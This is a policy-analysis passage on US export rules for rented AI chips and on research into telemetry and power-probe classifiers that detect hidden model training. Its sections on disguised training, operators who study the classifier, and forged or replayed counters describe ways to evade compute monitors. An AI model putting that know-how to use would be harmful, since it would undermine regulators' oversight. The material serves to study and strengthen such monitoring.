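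### A limit on chips rented abroad

The newest American rule counts capacity. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. Since 2022 the Bureau has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies appeared free to rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

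The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If a data center later starts to serve such customers, its owner or operator must obtain a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

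Reports give several dates for the rule because the Bureau released it in stages. The Bureau announced the rule on November 15, 2026, and filed it for public inspection the next day. Under its official text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, which was on November 19 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a license. The rule is binding now, but the Bureau is taking comments until January 19 and could still revise it.

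The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a score for a single chip that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses to decide which chips need a license:

*TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length*

The formula doubles the number of steps because each one counts as two operations. Published peak speeds already include that doubling, so TPP is the peak speed multiplied by the bit length, the number of bits used to store each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic its speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the score stays the same. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest one counts. Scoring chips this way removes much of the ambiguity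 about number formats that affected the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' scores. An H100 scores 15,800, so about 760 of them reach 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the news site TechCrunch's estimate of about 750. The number is much smaller for newer chips. Nvidia's B300 has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its score is at least 36,000, and about 330 of them would be enough.

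This limit is low even compared with earlier export rules. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but the Bureau never enforced it. The rule would have let each recipient buy chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. It would also have capped many countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s, according to the Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The new rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

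### How the rented-chip limit compares with a training threshold

If a Chinese company rented 750 H100s in Malaysia and used them all for a single training run at 34% utilization, it would perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. That is a fifth of the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and a fiftieth of the Californian threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The company would need about 15 months to reach the first and more than 12 years to reach the second.

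The Bureau argues that access on this scale can be used to train or run advanced models. That is plausible for training smaller models, fine-tuning, and running models trained by others, but much less plausible for training a frontier model from scratch. The limit makes more sense as a restriction on all AI work by these companies, including work that no training threshold would cover. An American developer could train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the United States without needing to consider the limit.

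The table compares the rules, using 34% utilization for the training thresholds.

| Rule | What counts | H100s needed to reach it | Who supplies the figure | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports (revoked) | Peak speed of a cluster: 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | About 101,000 | Cluster's owner | No system for measurement |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Operations to train a model: 10<sup>26</sup> | About 38,000 for 90 days | Developer | State enforcement, no routine measurement |
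| EU AI Act | Operations to train a model: 10<sup>25</sup> | About 3,800 for 90 days | Developer | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| Remote-access rule | Capacity provided to restricted customers: 12 million TPP | About 760 | Data center, through its chip supplier | License reviews and enforcement, no routine measurement |

Capacity is easier to establish than the number of operations performed. Establishing it requires only the type of chip, the number of chips and the terms of the rental, with no need to estimate utilization or decide whether recomputation counts. But the Bureau's measure is less precise, because a customer who leaves 800 H100s idle has the same aggregate TPP as one who runs them continuously.

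It isn't entirely clear whether a data center has to add together the capacity it provides to different customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on what a data center provides to "a" company from a restricted country. In WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the count covers the access that restricted companies receive, which would put unrelated customers into one total. If five Chinese companies each rented 200 H100s at the same site, the data center would need a license under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's.

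The count does cover "linked data centers", separate sites that operate as one pool of computing power, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies, giving it access to 3,500 chips without any single data center or linked group exceeding the limit. The Bureau can tell individual suppliers that they need a license for a particular shipment, but it would first have to discover what the customer was doing. Seferis and Fist wanted to solve this same problem by having providers pool their records.

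### Checking who the customer is

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier has to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers, and keep records of the answers. If the data center can't or won't give enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use.

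A license is necessary only above 12 million TPP, but the supplier has to ask about customers of any size, because ten small firms with 100 H100s each might all belong to the same parent company. The burden is still narrower than under the January 2024 proposal, since it falls on data centers with advanced chips and not on every firm that rents out a server. The new rule also applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States appears to be outside it. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

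A customer's ownership does not always determine whether a license is necessary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A data center operator with a perfect record of its customer's owners could still miss this arrangement unless it saw the customer's contracts or asked what the work was for.

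The exemption for recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, also depends on how the customer uses the chips. The Bureau considers these systems less of a threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The supplier must file a report with the Bureau to use the exemption.

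This brings back a problem that the capacity limit had otherwise avoided. A company with a large recommender system could also use its chips to train a language model, and the number of chips would not change. The filing records the data center's intended use, but somebody would have to look at the workloads to learn whether the customer was still using the chips only for recommendations.

Another part of the rule depends on metering. The Bureau now says that its October 2023 rule already required a license in some of these cases, for example when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data center's compute. To apply this test, a data center needs a record of how it divided its computing among customers, which an outside supplier cannot directly produce. The Bureau recommends that companies in violation report themselves.

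Lawyers have questioned whether the Bureau has the authority for all of this. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the Bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit authority over remote access. Congress had not passed the bill when the Bureau issued the rule. A successful legal challenge could therefore remove the duty to count rented capacity but leave the older controls on shipping chips in place.

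### Finding out where chips are

Governments have better evidence about shipments than about use. Under the new rule, exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license regardless of who the data center's customers are, because the Bureau thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up with prohibited users. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, so the Bureau will have a partial register of the chips that entered those countries, but no record of how they were used afterwards.

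The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to China. An independent party must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold to American customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The testing happens before anyone has used the chips, so it cannot show whether the buyer does this screening.

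Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Import figures would help the government notice missing chips. Total power use probably wouldn't reveal one restricted customer, because 750 H100s, with servers and cooling, draw roughly one megawatt, or 1% of the power of a 100-megawatt data center.

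G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received American approval in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. In February 2026 it published an assurance framework, which is its own account of how it controls its chips. Such a framework can make a company's procedures easier to examine, and the American government can make further exports depend on those procedures. The framework's value as evidence depends on whether someone outside G42 can compare it with the actual records.

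A chip can provide some evidence of its location without a visit from an inspector. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. The signature is a form of attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its identity or software. It identifies the chip, and the time it took to reply limits how far away the chip can be:

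*maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2*

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the signed reply 5 milliseconds after sending its request, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. In practice the distance is shorter, because signals travel more slowly in cables and the chip needs time to answer. A late reply proves much less, since network congestion can delay a message from a nearby chip. The check also fails if somebody has extracted the secret key and put it into another device.

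The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. Advanced chips would need a way to verify their location before they could be exported, and exporters would have to tell the Bureau about credible evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill was still before Congress in 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

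Even a perfect location check would not enforce the remote-access rule. The chip in the example could be in a Malaysian data center, where the exporter said it would be, while a company in Beijing rented it to train a model. The signed reply also would not show how long the chip had been working or whether it had been training a model or answering users' questions.

### What Nvidia can see

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software gives some evidence of how GPUs are used. It collects telemetry from a customer's GPUs, including power draw, utilization and memory activity, and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia first described it in December 2025 as an optional tool to help data centers find faults and wasted capacity. By December 2026 it covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia had announced that it would require cloud firms outside the United States to use it.

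A hundred thousand GPUs could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks if they were all H100s, but Nvidia sells millions of data-center chips a year, so the requirement could widen the coverage considerably. In most of the arrangements described so far, only the data center or the developer has a detailed record of what the chips did. With Fleet Intelligence, the manufacturer would have a second record of activity at many competing cloud firms.

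Nvidia has good reason to want telemetry from its chips. The remote-access rule makes suppliers responsible for asking about their customers' customers, and a supplier could use telemetry to notice when chips had stopped reporting or been moved. However, the readings come from data centers that other companies control, and Monfared and colleagues warned that anyone with full control of the host computer can forge or suppress counters. Nvidia also earns its money by selling chips to the firms it would be monitoring. None of the laws described here gives a regulator routine access to the readings.

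The telemetry doesn't identify who rented the chips, so Nvidia would still need the data center's customer records to apply the 12-million limit. It could estimate how much arithmetic a group of GPUs had done, using methods its engineers developed for internal clusters. It could also tell a recommender system from a language model in training if their readings differ enough.

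## How workloads are classified, and how well it works

Telemetry can show what type of work a chip is doing only if different types of work make the chip behave differently. Researchers have mostly studied the distinction between training and inference. Both involve running data through the model, but training has two further stages that leave their own traces.

### Why training and inference look different

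Training repeats a cycle called a step. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of data through the model. In the backward pass, they calculate gradients, which show how each weight should change. Finally, in the optimizer update, they use the gradients to adjust the weights.

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token and inference about 2, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a fundamental constraint, because a developer can't train the model without the extra work. But someone monitoring the chip doesn't know how much text it processed. A chip running enough inference may use as much energy as one that is training, so changes in its power draw over time can be more informative than the total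 energy.

The optimizer update seems to be the clearest sign of training. When Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the electric current flowing to a chip, the update distinguished training more than anything else did. The update involves little arithmetic, but the chip has to move a lot of data in and out of memory. Its arithmetic circuits are idle for much of that time, so its power drops briefly. The drop recurs with every training step, and inference has no update to cause one.

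Inference has two phases. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token at a time. During generation, the chip mostly waits for memory, so its activity looks unlike training. Prompt processing is much harder to distinguish from training because it is nearly the same computation as a training forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari tested a common measure of chip activity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 configurations of inference and similar work on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training. A rule that relied on this measure alone would misclassify about a third of them as training. To do better, a classifier has to use changes in the readings over time.

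Chips that train a model together also have to exchange data at every step. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the whole model and processes its own share of the data, and the chips combine their gradients before the update. If the model is too large for one chip, its weights are split across several, and each chip has to fetch the weights it lacks during the forward and backward passes. Inference on a large model also requires chips to exchange data, but not to combine gradients. A training run has little need for the internet, whereas a service that answers users' questions constantly receives and sends data over it.

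### How a provider would classify a workload

Heim and colleagues describe a procedure in which a compute provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. The list may be short, because most providers specialize in a few types of machine. The provider can then ignore workloads on smaller configurations.

Next, the provider collects readings from workloads of known types on each of those configurations. It can run the workloads itself or simulate them, and providers with similar hardware could pool their data.

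The provider then needs a way to sort new readings, and the simplest is a fixed rule. Such a rule might flag any job that keeps more than 10,000 accelerators working at a steady rate for a week while exchanging little data with the outside world. Customers can easily understand the rule, but anyone who knows it can try to keep a job just outside its limits. The provider can instead use a machine learning classifier, which finds patterns in the labeled readings. It can combine many weak signs, but its decisions are harder to explain to a customer who disputes them.

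Once the system is running, the provider identifies each customer who wants the listed hardware and asks what the hardware is for. The provider investigates if the classifier's result contradicts the customer's answer or if the classifier's confidence is low. For example, suppose a customer declares that 20,000 chips are answering users' questions, but two weeks of readings look like training. The provider would ask for an explanation, and the customer might reply that it fine-tunes its models whenever demand is low.

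When a customer declares its workload, the provider only has to decide whether the readings fit that one use. A customer with something to hide would have to make a false declaration, which a regulator could punish even if the provider never worked out exactly what the chips were doing.

### Accuracy on ordinary work

Much of the early evidence came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which Tang and colleagues released in 2022 with readings from more than 3,000 workloads on AI accelerators. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers built from this data reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Other researchers classified scientific and other high-performance computing jobs with similar success, in some cases using only power draw.

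Rahman and Tajdari collected a more varied set of readings for their June 2026 paper. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's standard management software provides:

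- how busy the chip's processors and its memory were (two readings)
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processors and the memory (two readings)
- data traffic to and from the rest of the computer (two readings)

Taking these readings doesn't noticeably slow the workload or give access to the customer's code or data. The pair used them to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many simple decision trees. Its first stage separates AI from other work and relies heavily on absolute levels, such as the amount of memory in use. Its second stage separates training from inference using patterns over time. It leaves out absolute levels because the classifier might otherwise just learn how much power or memory particular chips and models use.

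The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows. It recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training, so the number of false alarms depends on how much innocent work a provider checks. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows. The classifier gives a probability that a workload is training, so users can choose how to balance missed training against false alarms. A regulator looking for secret training could investigate at a fairly low probability, while a provider that wants to avoid wrongly accusing customers could wait for a higher one.

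These figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include most of the 421 runs of deliberately disguised training, although the paper presents them as results for undisguised work. On undisguised work alone, the classifier made no mistakes with new runs of workloads it had data on, and its accuracy averaged 97.6% when tested on a workload left out of its data.

A provider that buys new chips also needs to know whether its classifier will still work on them. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari built the classifier with data from eight of the nine GPU models and tried it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It made no errors on eight of the models and was over 99% accurate on the other, the B200. When the data came from a single consumer GPU, accuracy on data-center chips was often below 50%.

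The near-perfect results in the transfer test show that the classifier can handle familiar programs on an unfamiliar chip. They are weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar programs, which would be the more common problem for a provider with thousands of customers. Accuracy was slightly lower when the classifier was built and tested on the same GPU model, for example 95% on the laptop chip. This is probably because that test used workloads that weren't in the classifier's data, whereas many of the workloads in the transfer test had already run on other GPUs.

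In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second. Their main set has 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models (4 billion to 21 billion parameters) and 25 types of non-AI work. The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, and the models in each test were absent from its training data. Guessing "training" every time would have been right for 55% of the recordings.

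The probe's high speed was largely unnecessary. Nearly all the useful signal was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when the pair kept only one sample in 256. Cheaper equipment might therefore be enough, and there would be much less data to store.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to apply the result to a commercial service. The inference recordings contain only forward passes over fixed batches of text, without the token-by-token generation that takes up much of a chatbot's time. Every training recording also contains at least one complete optimizer update, because the researchers chose settings to ensure this. A large training run might go more than five seconds between updates, so a monitor would need longer recordings to be sure of catching one.

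The telemetry classifier's 98.2% and the probe's 97% are not directly comparable, because the first sorted windows into two groups, the second sorted them into three, and the two pairs of researchers used different workloads. Both pairs also ran all the workloads themselves, the weakness that Heim and colleagues had pointed out in earlier work. The runs in the telemetry study averaged less than three minutes, while a frontier training run can last for months and includes crashes, restarts and pauses to test the model.

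### Estimating a model's size

Performance counters inside a chip can give more detail than the nine standard readings. WAVE, a method from a 2026 conference paper by Xu and colleagues, uses these counters to check claims about a model's size during inference. This could show whether a cloud service was secretly running a smaller, cheaper model than its customers were paying for, or whether anyone was running a model above a size limit.

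The code repository *Wave*, from sept-usc, uses a chip's counters to check claims about a model's size. The counters record how much arithmetic the chip does and how much data it loads when it multiplies matrices. These amounts depend on the number and width of the model's layers. If a service claims that its model has at least 70 billion parameters, the program searches for a smaller model that would have produced the same counts. If it finds one, the counts don't support the claim. The check needs readings from only two generated tokens, and the team tested it on two consumer GPUs and an H100.

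WAVE's main drawback is that it slows the work down. It reads the counters with Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for examining code in detail. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200–5,300%, so a minute of ordinary work would take 13 to 54 minutes. Providers could not accept that for continuous monitoring, though an occasional check on a couple of tokens might be tolerable.

WAVE's reported accuracy is 87–93%, and its task is described as identifying types of inference. But the experiments in the repository test whether the method accepts true claims about a model's size and rejects false ones, using limits 25% above and below the real figure. WAVE's accuracy therefore isn't comparable with the 98.2% for telemetry. The method also doesn't address whether a chip is training a model.

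### When the operator disguises the work

A developer trying to avoid a compute threshold has good reason to disguise training as another kind of workload. Rahman and Tajdari tested such disguises in five rounds. In each round, they designed new ones, tried them against the existing classifier, and then rebuilt the classifier with examples of them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. In the last round, they assumed the operator had obtained the classifier and studied how it worked.

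The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected. The ranges cover different disguises within each round.

| Round | Classifier from before the round | Rebuilt classifier, without data on the disguise in question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
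| 5, operator has studied the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier detected every case of a disguise once its data included examples of that disguise. The right-hand column shows the results of a harder test, in which the pair left out one family of disguise and built the classifier from all the others. The average detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families that didn't involve inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% for all 20. In the hardest case, the rate was about 43%.

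These averages probably overstate how well a regulator could detect disguised workloads. They give every family of disguises equal weight, whereas a determined operator would look for the disguise that worked best. One family reduced detection to 59% even without inside knowledge. The classifier in the right-hand column had also been trained on other disguises that the pair invented in the same round. The middle column, where detection rates are often much lower, is closer to the position of a regulator facing a new type of disguise.

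Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage. The fourth round partly supports this, since the existing classifier caught most of the new disguises. But the same two people designed both the disguises and the defenses, and the defender always moved last. Rahman and Tajdari want more rounds in which the operator has studied the classifier, to find out whether it becomes harder to deceive in general or whether someone with inside knowledge can always defeat it.

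The results for training on several chips are the most encouraging for regulators, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. The rebuilt classifier detected each of the four families of multi-chip training at least 99.6% of the time. The pair think communication among the chips makes this training recognizable, and say the classifier learned to recognize traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic directly, so the classifier presumably detected it from its effects on readings such as power. A provider that measured the traffic directly might get even better results.

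Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and made 680 recordings of them with their probe. They tested the classifier on each disguise after building it with examples of the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. They then added a rule that checks for the brief drop in power during an optimizer update, and detection rose to at least 98%. This improvement is weak evidence of how the system would handle another new disguise, because they designed the rule for the fourth one. The rule also produced some extra false alarms on recordings that they hadn't used to set it.

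They suggest that workloads are substantially harder to disguise from the probe than from telemetry. However, they mistakenly give the telemetry study's average for unfamiliar disguises as 98.2%, which is the classifier's overall accuracy when its data included every disguise. The correct figure is 92.2%. This correction favors the probe, but the hardest cases in the two studies aren't equivalent. The operator in the telemetry study had examined the classifier beforehand, which may explain part of the difference between 43% and 48–88%.

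Disguising a training workload also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% across four models. At those rates, a run that would normally take 90 days would take 125 to 293 days. That is a serious delay for a company racing its competitors, but even 293 days is well within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for training a frontier model. The delay alone might not deter a developer with a strong reason for secrecy.

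The developer could avoid the delay by using more chips. A run that needs 38,000 H100s without disguise would need about 53,000 to 124,000 to finish in the same 90 days. The extra chips would make the project more expensive and more obvious to anyone metering the developer's compute. The disguise that was hardest to detect also limits how much training can change a model, so it would be more useful for modifying an existing model than for training one from scratch. These effects were measured on small models on one chip, and nobody has measured them for a frontier run.

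### Who controls the readings

All the telemetry results assume that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable when the suspect is a customer renting machines from an honest provider, because even though the customer controls the software that does the work, the provider controls the host computer and can read the chip's counters itself.

The assumption that the readings are genuine is much bigger when the suspect owns the machines. The owner could forge the counters, as Monfared and colleagues warned, or record the readings from a permitted workload and replay them while the chip did something else. A better classifier would not help, because it would still be classifying the wrong data.

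Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that this case would require. The monitoring software would have to read the counters through a path the owner can't interfere with. The hardware would have to sign the readings with a secret key, in a way that prevents anyone from replaying old ones. The chip would also have to attest that it was running the correct monitoring software, because an owner could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference. They simulated none of these protections and describe building them as the next problem to solve.

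An ordinary power meter can provide a partial check in the meantime. The pair connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's measurements with the power readings from the GPU's software. During ordinary workloads, the two rose and fell together almost watt for watt on average, with the plug reading about 76 watts higher because it also measured the rest of the computer. Individual readings could deviate from this pattern by tens of watts. Unlike the GPU's readings, the plug also showed that the rest of the computer used 180–230 watts during some of the disguised runs, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

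The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used offers stronger protection against false readings. An auditor would own it, and an operator could change its readings only by changing the current to the chip, which would generally mean changing the workload. But it is less convenient than software. The operator has to let someone in to install it, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably need to monitor the site continuously. The auditor would also have to make sure that nobody tampered with the probe or moved it to a different cable. Fully covering a site with 50,000 chips would take 50,000 probes, and such detailed measurements might reveal secrets about the models.

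An auditor could combine the two methods by putting probes on a random sample of chips and comparing the results with the operator's telemetry for the whole site. If the operator didn't know which chips had probes, it would have to make any falsified telemetry match the real current everywhere. This would require fewer probes, but nobody has yet tried it on a working cluster.

### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

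The largest machines in either study had eight GPUs, while a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s would need more than 4,700 such machines. The largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp used only a single chip. Large clusters also use a different type of link between machines than between chips in the same machine, and the classifiers have no data on links between machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain easy to recognize because it requires so much communication. That seems plausible, and their results with several chips are consistent with this, but neither study tested it at that scale.

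Neither study's categories include reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces many outputs and receives scores for them. Developers now use it heavily in post-training, and its traces could resemble those of inference because the chips spend much of their time generating text. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test services with many simultaneous users, large data-processing jobs or predictive analytics. They also don't list any recommender systems among their workloads, so their results don't show whether telemetry could help enforce the exemption for these systems in the American rule on rented chips.

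All the hardware was from Nvidia, with no AMD or Huawei chips and no Google TPUs. The disguises used ordinary AI software, so an operator who could write specialized low-level code might find better ones.

Compute providers are in the best position to fill these gaps, because many of them already collect readings from very large jobs. But they usually lack reliable labels, since they can't look at a customer's code to find out what a job was. A provider could ask some customers for temporary access to their code, use it to label the readings from real training and inference, and build a classifier. It could then classify other jobs from the readings alone. Those customers would have to trust the provider with their code, and the provider would probably have to repeat the process as hardware and training methods changed.

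## What a workload label can and cannot tell a regulator

A classifier that recognizes 98.9% of training can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a compute provider checks 1,000 large jobs that their owners declared as something other than training, and 10 of them are actually training. The provider uses the classifier from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At those rates, it would flag about 40 jobs, and about 30 of them would not be training.

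- Of the 10 training jobs, it flags 98.9%, or about 10.
- Of the 990 other jobs, it flags 3.06%, or about 30.

So only about 10 of the 40 flags are correct, or one in four. The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of jobs that really are training:

| Training jobs among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
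| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |

Nobody knows the base rate of training. It is probably high among all the jobs of a leading developer, since Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. But once customers have declared their training, the remaining jobs should contain very little of it. The share of flags that are false alarms therefore rises as customers declare more honestly.

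The 98.9% figure is also optimistic for this group. If a job declared as inference turns out to be training, its owner may have disguised it, and the classifier detected only about 43% of jobs that used the hardest unfamiliar disguise. At that rate, it would flag about 4 of the 10 training jobs and miss the other 6, while still flagging the same 30 correctly declared jobs. About one flag in eight would be correct.

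A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability of training before it flags a job. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training, a stricter setting that detects 90% of training and wrongly flags 0.5% of other work would give 9 correct flags and 5 false ones, and would miss one training job. A looser setting that detects 99.9% of training and wrongly flags 10% of other work would give 10 correct flags and 99 false ones. (Both pairs of rates are invented.) With detection still at 98.9%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

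### Why more readings may not help

These calculations apply the error rates to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. A 30-day job has about 173,000 such windows. If 3.06% of an innocent job's windows looked like training, the job would produce about 5,300 false alarms. A provider that investigated a customer whenever a single window was flagged would investigate nearly everyone.

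The provider could instead flag a job only if more than half of its windows looked like training. If each window were an independent test, this would solve the problem within an hour. A job that wasn't training would have about 7 of its 240 windows misclassified, and the chance of it having more than 120 misclassified would be practically zero.

The windows aren't independent. Neighboring windows share half their readings, and even windows days apart usually come from the same program on the same chips. If a service looks like training because its users send very long prompts, it will probably look that way all month. In the extreme case, the classifier would always be wrong about 3% of innocent jobs and never about the rest, and a month of readings would be no more informative than the first 30 seconds. The truth is probably somewhere between that case and full independence, but an error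 rate per window can't show how closely the errors are correlated.

The study's benign workloads were 537 runs of fewer than 60 programs, so two programs that the classifier always labeled as training could account for an error rate of about 3%. To find the rate for whole jobs, a provider would have to test the classifier on many unrelated jobs. If it produced no false alarms on 3,000 of them, the provider could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%.

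A different kind of evidence is more useful than more readings of the same kind. If the provider also had a test based on network traffic, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, it could run that test on the 40 flagged jobs. The test would flag the 10 training jobs again but only about one of the other 30, so 10 of the roughly 11 remaining flags would be correct.

### Work that fits two labels

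Reinforcement learning would be hard to label even with a perfect classifier, because it combines inference and training. The model generates several answers to each task, usually with the same software that companies use to serve customers. The developer's system uses the answers' scores to update the weights, and the updated model then generates the next batch.

Generation usually takes most of the time in a reinforcement learning cycle. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured it at 49% of each cycle in one test and 58% in another with longer answers. Earlier measurements they collected ranged from about 70% to over 90%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the share was 84% for a coding model and 91% for a math model with answers limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more.

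Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured energy use during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They found that generating answers took 87% of the energy for the post-training specific to the larger, 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and they describe this generation as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". The chips that updated the weights were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for those answers.

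When training involves both generating answers and updating the model's weights, developers often give the two tasks to separate groups of chips. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a project that used 16 GPUs to generate answers and 8 to update the weights. A classifier that examined each GPU separately could reasonably label the 16 as inference, although all 24 were training one model. To label the whole job correctly, the provider would have to notice that the two groups belonged together. Network traffic might show this, because the 8 GPUs sent new weights to the other 16 after every update, and a public chatbot doesn't need such transfers.

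Generating answers for reinforcement learning may also produce a distinctive pattern of chip activity. In the simplest setup, the model update can't start until the longest answer is complete, so chips that finish early have to wait. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. A commercial service doesn't have to wait for its longest answer before starting other work, so a classifier might be able to distinguish it from training. However, neither of the recent classifier studies included reinforcement learning.

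Synthetic data is even harder to label. A developer has an existing model write text or solve problems, then trains another model on the results. Generating the data is technically inference, and it may happen months before the training and on different machines. For Olmo 3, the developers generated data on a separate supercomputer with AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this used slightly more energy than all the final training runs combined. Someone monitoring only that supercomputer could have correctly labeled the work as inference without learning that it was part of a training project.

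The share of compute spent on synthetic data varies widely. In *It's All Training* (2026), a small project that trained models entirely on synthetic data, generation took 10,804 of about 16,000 GPU-hours, or 67%. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), generation took 27% of total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion. These are very small models, so the percentages are a poor guide to frontier projects.

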